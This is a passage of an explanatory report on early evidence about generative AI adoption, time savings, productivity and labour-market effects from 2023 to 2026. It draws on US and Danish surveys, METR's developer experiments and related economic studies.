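# Early measured evidence on AI adoption and aggregate productivity, 2023–2025

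## How many workers and firms used generative AI, and why do the counts differ?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a prompt. It became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2025, economists made the first large measurements of how many people and firms used it, and began to look for effects on pay, working hours and national output. They mostly studied chatbots and assistants for writing or coding. The agents of 2026 are more capable and carry out long tasks largely on their own, so the early numbers are a poor guide to their effects.

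Economists usually frame the question in terms of labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Its sources of growth include capital deepening, which means more equipment, software and buildings for each hour of work, and total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. A boom in data centers adds to capital even before office workers use AI, while any productivity gain from a clerk drafting the same letters faster with a free chatbot would count toward TFP.

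The effect of chatbots on national output depends on what share of workers use them, for what share of their hours, how much time they save in those hours, and whether the saved time becomes output. The first three shares multiply to give the share of all working time saved, so if any one of them is small, the total is small. If a quarter of workers use a chatbot for a tenth of their hours and save a fifth of the time in those hours, they save half a percent of all working time.

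The economists Crane, Green and Soto compared 16 surveys and found that estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

### Counting workers

The best-known count of workers comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), a working paper revised in February 2025. It uses the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The survey company Qualtrics draws respondents from a panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the country. To compensate, Qualtrics invites people in set proportions by age, sex, race, education, income and region. Bick, Blandin and Deming then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's large household survey, on those traits and on employment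 and occupation. The August and November 2024 waves together had 10,343 responses.

Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and said whether they had heard of it. Those who had heard of it and had a job then answered the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Another question covered use outside work. Overall, 39.6 percent of adults used generative AI at work or outside it, and 26.5 percent of workers used it for their job. Follow-up questions about the previous week gave lower figures: 22.9 percent of workers had used it at work at least once, and 9.0 percent, or about a third of those who used it for their job, had used it every workday.

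An online panel may attract people who are comfortable with technology, which would inflate a count of AI users. Bick and colleagues put the same questions to a second panel, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, in December 2024 and found that 40.7 percent used generative AI overall and 27.1 percent used it for work. This is reassuring about the Qualtrics panel, but the second panel is also online and could have the same bias. The Pew Research Center provides a better check because it drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent in the RPS. The two figures are only roughly comparable because Pew asked at least six months earlier, which would lower its figure, but counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, which would raise it.

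The RPS question copies one that the CPS first asked workers about computers in October 1984, so the two technologies can be compared. Bick and colleagues date the mass-market computer from the IBM PC's release in August 1981. By this dating, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job in year three (1984), and 26.5 percent used generative AI for theirs in year two, so generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC. It spread far faster outside work, where 34 percent of adults used it, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. Overall use was also higher than internet use at the same stage, which was about 20 percent of the population in the second year after 1995, the year Bick and colleagues use as the internet's starting point.

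How much faster generative AI spread than the PC depends on the launch years chosen. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all went on sale in 1977, and counting from then, PCs reached 25 percent adoption in year seven. Bick and colleagues mention this, and add that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Equal adoption rates also do not imply equal benefits, because an employer who bought a PC in 1984 paid a good deal for it and presumably expected a return, whereas a worker can try a chatbot for free.

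*Management Science* later published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* with higher figures for the same late-2024 surveys: 45 percent of adults used generative AI, 27 percent of workers had used it in the past week and 10 percent had used it every workday. In the online appendix, Bick, Blandin and Deming trace the increase to a randomized test in August 2025. One group of respondents got the original order of questions, first whether they had heard of generative AI and then whether they used it. The other group was asked directly about use, and only non-users could then give never having heard of it as their reason. The share who had heard of generative AI was 79.6 percent in the first group and 88.4 percent in the second, while the share of users among those who had heard of it was about the same in both. The economists suspect that some people had said they had not heard of it in order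 to finish the survey sooner.

They therefore reweighted the 2024 answers to match the higher awareness, which added 5 to 6 percentage points to reported use. Multiplying 39.6 percent by the ratio of the two awareness rates gives 44 percent, so the size of the correction is about right. The correction assumes that the bias of August 2025 already existed a year earlier. Awareness under the old question order barely changed between the two dates, which supports that assumption.

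On the corrected basis, the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from about 31 percent in November 2024 to about 41 percent in November 2025, according to Allen's figures. Weekly use reached 35 percent and daily use 12 percent.

### Counting firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) counts businesses instead. It covers about 1.2 million US nonfarm businesses with employees, split into six panels. A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business gets it every twelve weeks, and roughly one in ten responds. From September 2023 the survey asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The question's examples included machine learning and voice recognition, so the answers cover all types of AI, not only generative AI.

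*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said they used AI when the survey began. The share rose to 5.4 percent in February 2024 and about 10 percent by late 2025. Bick and colleagues quote the February 2024 figure as a rate for generative AI, although the survey question was broader.

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions", and the rate rose to about 17 percent. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording was deliberately narrow, meant to capture AI that mattered to what a firm sells and exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. That choice was defensible in 2023, but it suited chatbots poorly because drafting emails is one of the main things people use them for.

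Reported AI use kept growing under the new wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of Census data, shows it rising from 17.3 percent of all firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence, as the software developer Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The first two readings with the new term were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, the latter for the two weeks to November 1. The new name seems to have made little difference, though two surveys are limited evidence.

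The Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions on AI. The second supplement ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used about 117,000 responses to it and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function. The rate was 32 percent when firms were weighted by their number of workers.

### Why the counts differ

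A third survey widens the range of estimates further. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 senior executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). The table compares its results with the others, with figures from Allen and from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, all from around the end of 2025.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
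| RPS | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| RPS | Workers who did so in the past week | 35% |
| BTOS | Firms that used any AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| BTOS | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| BTOS | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% |
| BTOS | The same, weighted by employment | 41% |
| SBU | Firms that use any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
| SBU | Firms that use language models, weighted by employment | 54% |

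Much of the spread comes from whether researchers count firms that use AI, workers employed by those firms, or workers who use AI themselves. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 210, for a total of 300 workers. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, 20 percent of firms have adopted it. Those two firms employ 220 workers, so employment-weighted adoption is 73 percent. If half of those 220 workers use AI themselves, 37 percent of all workers are users.

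The example is exaggerated, but the real economy shows the same pattern. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but 56 percent of employment. These firms also have the highest rate of AI use, at 40.7 percent in Willison's averages of Census data to early October 2026, compared with 23.3 percent for firms with one to four employees. A random sample of workers will therefore include many people from large firms with high adoption, while a random sample of firms will consist mostly of small businesses.

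Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the biggest reason for the disagreement. But weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's BTOS figure only from 18 to 32 percent, less than half of the executives' 78, which limits how much those differences can explain. John Haltiwanger, a co-author of the Census paper, warned in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that many people had read the figure of nearly 80 percent as a share of firms. He is right about the misreading, but the SBU's rate is still 69 percent without employment weights. Although that sample contains far more large firms than the population does, something besides firm size must also contribute to the gap.

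Question wording is the most likely explanation. Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics and image processing, and could tick any that their firm used. A list reminds people of technologies that a single general question does not. The best evidence comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors, 2026), which compares the BTOS with the main European survey of firms. European firms choose from eight technologies and report any use for business purposes. On average, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production.

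If US firms followed the European pattern, the 7 percent that reported using AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34 percent used it for any purpose. Bick and his co-authors conclude that the gap between workers and firms was "mostly illusory", which is a stronger claim than their own numbers support. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, it got 17 percent, half the prediction. The October 2025 figure for production, 10 percent, would have implied 45 percent. Bick and his co-authors suggest that the missing list of technologies accounts for part of the shortfall, and the supplements, which include more detailed questions, find higher rates. Wording clearly matters a great deal, but it is still unclear how much of the remaining gap it explains.

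The reference period matters less. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, while the RPS headline question has no time limit and so includes occasional users. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers reported use on the RPS headline question, and 35 percent reported use in the past week on the follow-up.

The remaining explanation is that some workers use AI without their employer knowing, for example by opening a chatbot in a browser. Workplace surveys from 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of this. Allen doubts that it still drives the differences, given how many executives report AI use at their firms. He also notes that only 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI, and excluding them would raise the rate only from 18 to about 20 percent.

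A respondent who doesn't know whether colleagues use AI may answer no, and the supplement contains a hint that many did. Firms that reported AI use by their workers account for 41 percent of employment. In the RPS, 35 percent of all workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week. If both figures were right and covered the same workplaces, about 85 percent of the people at those firms would have to be weekly users, which is hard to believe.

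The RPS includes government employees and the BTOS does not, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap. BTOS respondents may miss much of the AI use at their firms, or the RPS may count too many users, and probably both are true to some degree. The executives' higher figures support the first explanation. A mid-2025 Gallup survey, also cited by Allen, gives a little support to the second. It found that 8 percent of workers used AI daily, compared with 12 percent in the RPS that November.

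For most purposes, the BTOS is the better guide to how many businesses have adopted AI, and the RPS is better for how many people use generative AI at work. The SBU comes closest to an upper limit, which is the share of people whose employer uses AI anywhere in the business.

### Widespread but shallow

These rates don't measure how extensively a firm or worker uses AI. The supplement suggests that use within firms is limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that more than two thirds of executives across four countries use AI regularly, but that average use is only 1.5 hours a week.

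The most detailed evidence on workers comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), for which Bick, Blandin and colleagues added questions about individual tasks to the RPS. Because they couldn't ask each respondent about thousands of possible tasks, they identified the worker's exact occupation and looked up its ten most important tasks in ONET, a government database of occupations. Workers then marked which of the ten their job involves, and which of those generative AI helps with. Four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026 gave adoption rates for each task among the people who do it.

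The economists call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70 percent. Among tasks, two in five have adoption above 20 percent and none exceeds 70 percent. Adoption is among the highest for data analysis and writing, and among the lowest for manual work and work involving direct contact with people.

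The ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61 percent of use in chatbot conversation logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but 22 percent in the RPS. Bick and colleagues attribute much of this gap to classification. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a contract looks like someone who edits documents, because the logs usually do not include the user's occupation. The logs also leave out people who have never used a chatbot, who are still the majority in most occupations and tasks.

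It is less clear why one worker uses generative AI and a colleague with the same duties does not, though experience seems to be part of the reason. People who have used it for longer use it for more of their tasks, and those whose job includes one task well suited to it are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues interpret this as a sign that learning to use the tool takes a one-time effort, which workers make for an obvious use and then benefit from in others. If they are right, workers within an occupation will use it for more of their tasks even where the headline adoption rate has stopped rising.

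## How much working time did it save, and what would that be worth in output?

To estimate generative AI's effect on output, Bick and colleagues also asked RPS respondents how much time they spent using it and how much time it saved them.

### Hours of use and hours saved

Users reported how many days they had used generative AI for work in the previous week and picked a range for the time they spent on it per day. These answers give only upper and lower bounds on the total time. Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days, used generative AI on several of those days but not all, and spent between 15 minutes and an hour on it each time. The lower bound is two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3 percent of the week's hours, and the upper bound is four days of an hour each, or 10 percent.

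In November 2024, 21.7 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week, for between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their work hours. Averaged over all workers, with non-users counted as zero, that is between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of work hours. In the published version, which corrects for question order, Bick and colleagues give a range of 1 to 7 percent.

In the November survey, users then estimated how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work that week without generative AI. About 33 percent answered an hour or less, 26 percent two hours, 20 percent three hours and 20 percent four hours or more. A third of daily users chose four hours or more, compared with 12 percent of those who had used it on only one day.

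Bick and colleagues divided each user's saved hours by the hours that person had worked, and the average was 5.4 percent, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Including non-users, who by definition save nothing, lowers the average to 1.4 percent of all hours, or about 34 minutes per worker per week. The two averages are consistent if "users" means the roughly 26 percent of workers who use generative AI for their job. If it meant only the 21.7 percent who had used it in the past week, the second average would be closer to 1.2 percent.

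Savings varied a lot by occupation. Computer and mathematical workers used generative AI in nearly 12 percent of their hours and saved 2.5 percent of their working time, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Personal service workers used it in 1.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.4 percent.

### From saved hours to output

To convert hours into output, Bick and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output depends on labor, capital and TFP. They assume that workers spend every saved hour producing more in the same job, as if the workforce had supplied extra hours. An extra hour from a highly paid worker counts for more, because in a competitive labor market wages reflect what each worker produces. The formula is:

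change in output ≈ labor's share × (wage-weighted hours saved ÷ wage-weighted hours worked)

Labor's share is the part of production costs that goes to workers. The formula includes it because extra labor without extra equipment raises output less than proportionally.

Suppose an economy has two workers who each work 40 hours, one for $60 an hour and the other for $20. If the better-paid worker saves two hours and the other saves none, together they save 2.5 percent of all hours. Weighted by wages, the saving is $120 out of a total wage bill of $3,200, or 3.75 percent. With a labor share of 0.57, output rises by 2.1 percent.

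In the RPS, users of generative AI earn more than average, so weighting by wages raises the time saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent of hours. Multiplying this by a labor share of 0.57 gives a potential gain of 1.1 percent in both output and labor productivity.

The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) describes the 1.1 percent gain as an increase in the level of output by the second half of 2024 relative to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. Spread over two years, the gain would have added about half a percentage point to annual growth. If time savings then stopped rising, output would stay 1.1 percent higher, but generative AI would add nothing further to growth.

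### Comparisons with experiments and with Acemoglu's forecast

Bick and colleagues check the result by calculating the gain it implies for each hour of use. They take the midpoint of each worker's bounds, weight by wages, and find that generative AI assisted 5.7 percent of work hours. Dividing 1.9 by 5.7 gives a gain of 33 percent per hour of use, so an hour with the tool replaces an hour and 20 minutes without it. Randomized experiments with writers, consultants and programmers found an average gain of 27 percent.

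The two figures are close, but the check is weaker than it looks because the hours of use are so uncertain. Without wage weights, dividing the 1.4 percent of time saved by the upper and lower bounds on hours of use, 5.4 and 1.3 percent, gives a saving of 26 to 108 percent per hour of use. A comparison across occupations suggests a lower figure. In November 2024, occupations that used generative AI for 10 percentage points more of their hours saved only 1.7 points more time. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) reported that this difference had doubled to 3.5 points in 2025 data. The experimental average isn't settled either. A meta-analysis, *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, puts the average gain on a task at about 17 percent.

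The best-known forecast before these surveys came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He started with the roughly 20 percent of tasks that AI could affect and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He then multiplied this by the experimental gain of 27 percent and by labor's share of 0.57. Bick and colleagues' estimate has the same structure, so it is easy to see where the two differ.

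| Inputs | Share of work | Gain per hour or task | Labor's share | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | 5.7% | 33% | 0.57 | 1.1% |
| The same, with the gain from experiments | 5.7% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.9% |
| The same, with the gain from the meta-analysis | 5.7% | 17% | 0.57 | 0.6% |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.7% |

The totals are similar, but Acemoglu expected his gain to take ten years, while Bick and colleagues' figure is for the second year after ChatGPT's release. If workers' reports are right, the share of work that uses generative AI had already passed his ten-year figure by late 2024, though a share of hours is not quite the same as a share of tasks. Later forecasts are mostly higher. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that generative AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent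 by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used a framework like Acemoglu's and estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual TFP growth, depending on the inputs they chose.

### Does saved time become output?

The most doubtful assumption is that workers use all of their saved time to produce more. Someone who finishes a report early without the employer's knowledge may take a longer break, which is good for the worker but adds nothing to output. For this reason, Bick and colleagues call their 1.1 percent a potential gain. Bick told the St. Louis Fed that he expects workers to keep the saved time only temporarily, because firms will eventually notice and will then be "just going to expect more output". That seems plausible for jobs with a steady supply of further work, but it is less clear for a receptionist or a security guard, whose employer pays for presence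 as much as for output.

Even a worker who goes straight to the next task may not raise the firm's output. If an analyst drafts memos in half the time but the same manager still has to approve them, the memos pile up. The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, expects such bottlenecks to delay the gains in aggregate data until firms reorganize. The formula also treats one worker's labor as a perfect substitute for another's, and Bick and colleagues note that the gain would be smaller if it were not.

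Other assumptions push the estimate down. The formula holds capital fixed, but firms with more effective labor would normally invest in more equipment over time. If capital grew in proportion, output would eventually rise by the full 1.9 percent instead of 1.1. The formula also holds TFP fixed, apart from the saved hours, so it excludes better products and new ways of organizing work. A survey of workers cannot measure savings from tasks that a firm has fully automated, because no one is left doing those tasks to report the time saved. Some users also focus on doing better work instead of faster work, and the question about hours does not measure that improvement.

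### Can users judge how much time they save?

People rarely know how long a task would have taken without a tool they used. The best evidence of how wrong they can be comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers and gave them 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude models of the time.

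Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from about 2 to 39 percent longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the 20 percent saving they believed they had made.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR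 concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore cannot be assumed to apply to later coding tools.

It still matters that skilled people misjudged the effect on their own work by about 39 percentage points. The RPS question also gives users no way to report that the tool slowed them down, because its lowest answer is "less than 1 additional hour". This alone would bias the average upward.

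Still, the error METR measured should not be applied to all the time savings in the RPS. METR's programmers were experts working on code they knew very well, where an assistant helps least, while RPS respondents most often name writing as the task where generative AI helps. Experiments on writing and customer support measured performance directly and found gains. Poleg points out in *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* that users can also underestimate the time they save, because they may not notice small savings. The 1.4 percent figure probably somewhat overstates the time saved, but the evidence does not show by how much.

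### The estimate since 2024

The reported savings have grown since the first survey. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series that Bick, Blandin and Deming publish through the St. Louis Fed's database FRED, shows them rising from 1.41 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.00 percent in late 2025, then to 2.16 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.17 percent in the second. A separate survey with different respondents gives a similar US figure. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers used generative AI in 5.2 percent of their hours in early 2026 and put the time saved at 2.3 percent, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 percent in six European countries.

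Hours of use grew at a similar pace. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that they rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of work hours by the second quarter of 2026. Time saved was then 34 percent of hours of use, no higher than when the series began. By users' own reports, the increase in time saved came from using generative AI for more of the working week, while the time saved per hour of use did not improve. This is surprising given how much the models improved, though people may have extended their use to tasks where it helps less.

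The FRED series has no wage weights, so rerunning the formula means assuming that weighting by wages still raises the saving by the same proportion as in 2024. On that assumption, the saving rises from 2.17 to 2.9 percent of hours, which, with a labor share of 0.57, implies a potential output gain of about 1.7 percent since 2022. The same method roughly reproduces the updated estimate in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), which put the gain at up to 1.3 percent. Over three and a half years, a 1.7 percent gain is still about half a percentage point a year, so the implied contribution to growth has not sped up.

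### What executives report

Executives can observe revenue and staffing as well as time, so their estimates are a useful comparison. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said AI had raised their firms' labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a further 3.0 percent in 2026.

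The executives also reported how much AI had changed their firms' revenue and headcount, and those answers imply much smaller gains. AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services, and by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Only a small part of these gains came from capital deepening. The gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to develop better products or reach more customers, and a question about saved hours would largely miss those benefits.

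The revenue-based figures are close to what the RPS implies for the same year. Time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points of work hours during 2025, or about 0.5 percent of output under the formula. The match is rough because the executives' answers cover all types of AI and revenue can rise through higher prices. The executives' direct estimate, 1.8 percent, is more than three times the 0.5 percent implied by the RPS.

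Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap between perceived and revenue-based gains mainly to delay, because firms improve their work first and earn more from it later. Executives may also overrate a tool they have just paid for, as METR's programmers overrated theirs. If delay is the main reason, revenue per worker at these firms should catch up over the next few years. The executives expect AI to raise it by more than 2 percent in finance and high-skill services in 2026.

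## Did pay or working hours change in Denmark?

If generative AI saves workers time, they might earn more or work fewer hours. Denmark is a good place to check because its tax authorities record every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked these records to two large surveys of chatbot use and found no measurable effect on pay or hours.

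### Comparing users with non-users

The two economists ran surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, and each time invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed each survey. They worked in 11 occupations with tasks that chatbots can speed up: software development, IT support, marketing, journalism, teaching, law, accounting, financial advice, human resources, customer support and office clerical work. The sample therefore covers jobs where an effect should appear early, not the whole Danish workforce.

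Chatbot users already earned about 7 percent more than similar non-users before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison of their pay would be misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that in November 2022 future chatbot users earned 42,000 kroner a month and similar non-users earned 40,000, and that two years later they earned 44,100 and 42,000. Pay rose 5 percent in both groups, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero, even though users still earn more.

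The method assumes that pay would have grown equally in both groups without chatbots. That would be wrong if, for example, ambitious workers both try new tools and get bigger raises. To limit this problem, the economists compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT's launch, so the main estimates subtract that trend.

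As another check, the economists compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, whether or not each person used a chatbot. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. An employer's policy also depends less on a worker's career prospects than the worker's own decision to use a chatbot does. Encouragement raised the share of users by 36 percentage points, so if using a chatbot raised pay by 3 percent, average pay should have grown about 1.1 percent more in the encouraged group. However, encouragement was not random, and firms that promote chatbots may differ in other ways that affect pay.

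### Small time savings and flat pay

By late 2024, 43 percent of the workers had an employer who encouraged chatbot use. Of these workers, 83 percent had used a chatbot for their job and 21 percent used one daily, compared with 47 and 8 percent of workers without encouragement.

Users estimated that chatbots saved them 2.8 percent of their work hours on average, about half the 5.4 percent that US users reported. They saved 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day. Average savings ranged from 0.6 percent for teachers who were not encouraged to use chatbots to 6.8 percent for marketing professionals who were. Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers, including some who did not use them. Some teachers, for example, now had to spot homework that students had written with AI.

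The pay records ran to June 2024. The estimated average effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the confidence intervals excluded effects larger than 1 percent. Estimates for single occupations were less precise and generally excluded only effects above 6 percent. The comparison based on employers' encouragement found no difference in pay either. Total hours and wage bills also changed similarly in workplaces with many chatbot users and workplaces with few.

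In the survey, 97 percent of workers said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard compared these answers with reported time savings and estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the savings reached workers as higher pay. At 7 percent, someone who saves 2.8 percent of their hours would earn 0.2 percent more. This estimate relies on workers' own impressions because the pay records are not precise enough to detect such a small effect. Workers may find it hard to judge whether their last raise would have been smaller without a chatbot.

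Because of the same imprecision, the null result does not rule out a small rise in pay. A rise of the full 2.8 percent would have shown up in the records, but employers rarely pass on the full gain. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Swedish study in which workers received about 26 percent of productivity gains specific to them. At that rate, Danish users' pay would have risen by 0.7 percent, which is within the 1 percent bound. The records therefore suggest that workers did not receive the whole gain, but are too imprecise to determine whether they received a normal share of it or nothing.

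### The 2026 revision

In March 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard published a revision under a new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. It used the same surveys but extended the pay records to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. They again found no effect on pay or hours, but their main upper bound on the size of any effect rose from 1 to 2 percent.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
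|---|---|---|
| Last month of pay records | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Comparison group for chatbot users | All non-users | Non-users without employer encouragement |
| Comparison between workplaces | By share of workers using chatbots | By whether the employer encouraged use |
| Effects on users' pay ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |

The estimates were still near zero, so the wider bound does not mean that an effect had begun to appear. The new comparison group leaves out non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, because their colleagues' use might have affected them. The revision also estimates a separate effect for each year after the launch, instead of one for the whole period. Both changes leave fewer observations for each estimate, which probably explains the loss of precision.

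The bound also depends on subtracting the earlier trend in users' pay. If chatbots raise pay gradually, this adjustment can remove part of their effect. The revision's month-by-month estimates, which leave the trend in, exclude only effects above 3 percent. The average time saving is slightly smaller than that, so it is hard to rule out even that pay rose in full proportion to the time saved.

The revision focuses more on how work changed. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training, compared with about 17 percent where employers had taken such steps. Roughly a quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into workplace routines, and a third involved checking AI output or compliance with rules. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that employers adapted to the technology by rearranging tasks, without changing total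 hours or pay.

They also found that users were more likely to change occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users increased their work in their current occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users. Chatbots may have helped people take on unfamiliar work, or people in new jobs may have found chatbots more useful, and the economists accept both explanations. Users who switched generally moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change jobs to earn more, so much of that difference probably comes from the move itself. Too few users switched to raise users' average pay noticeably.

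### Could output have risen anyway?

Output can rise while pay and hours stay flat. If an accountant serves more clients in the same hours for the same salary, the employer earns more profit or the clients pay lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test this, because their data on firms' finances end in 2022. Nearly half of users also said chatbots improved the quality of their work, which might not show up in pay either. Leisure seems to be a less important explanation. In the first version of their paper, 80 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks and fewer than 10 percent said they took longer breaks, though some may have been reluctant to admit this.

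Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity at European firms by 4 percent and found no adverse effect on employment. They attribute the gain to capital deepening, so it may not carry over to workplaces where staff only use an inexpensive chatbot.

Danish wage-setting might also hide an effect. For example, collective agreements largely fix teachers' pay, so a school cannot easily reward a teacher who becomes more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that most workers in their sample negotiate pay every year. They also found that gains were no clearer for software developers and marketing professionals than for teachers, even though their pay is more flexible. This eases the concern somewhat, but the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

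The results for heavy users are more informative. There was no detectable gain in pay for daily users, people who had adopted chatbots by the 2023 survey, or people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. An effect should be easier to find in the last group, since an hour is more than a tenth of a normal working day. Either those workers overestimated their savings or their employers did not pay them for the gains.

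A market-wide effect would be harder to detect, because if chatbots changed the pay of all accountants equally, a difference-in-differences comparison of users and non-users would show nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of all Danish hours and earnings, about 20 percent, and that 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their own pay. A large market-wide effect therefore seems unlikely, but these checks could easily miss a change of 1 percent.

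The survey also reached only people who held a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it missed anyone chatbots had already pushed out. The economists therefore also followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed similarly whether or not the employer encouraged chatbot use.

Humlum and Vestergaard think the results may apply to the United States, because Danish workers use chatbots about as much as Americans do and Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as US firms. However, US users report larger time savings, and collective agreements cover far fewer US workers. A bigger limitation is that the pay records stop in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the agents that came into wide use later.

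### Young workers in the United States

A US study with more recent data found a large change in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could help with or take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment among workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

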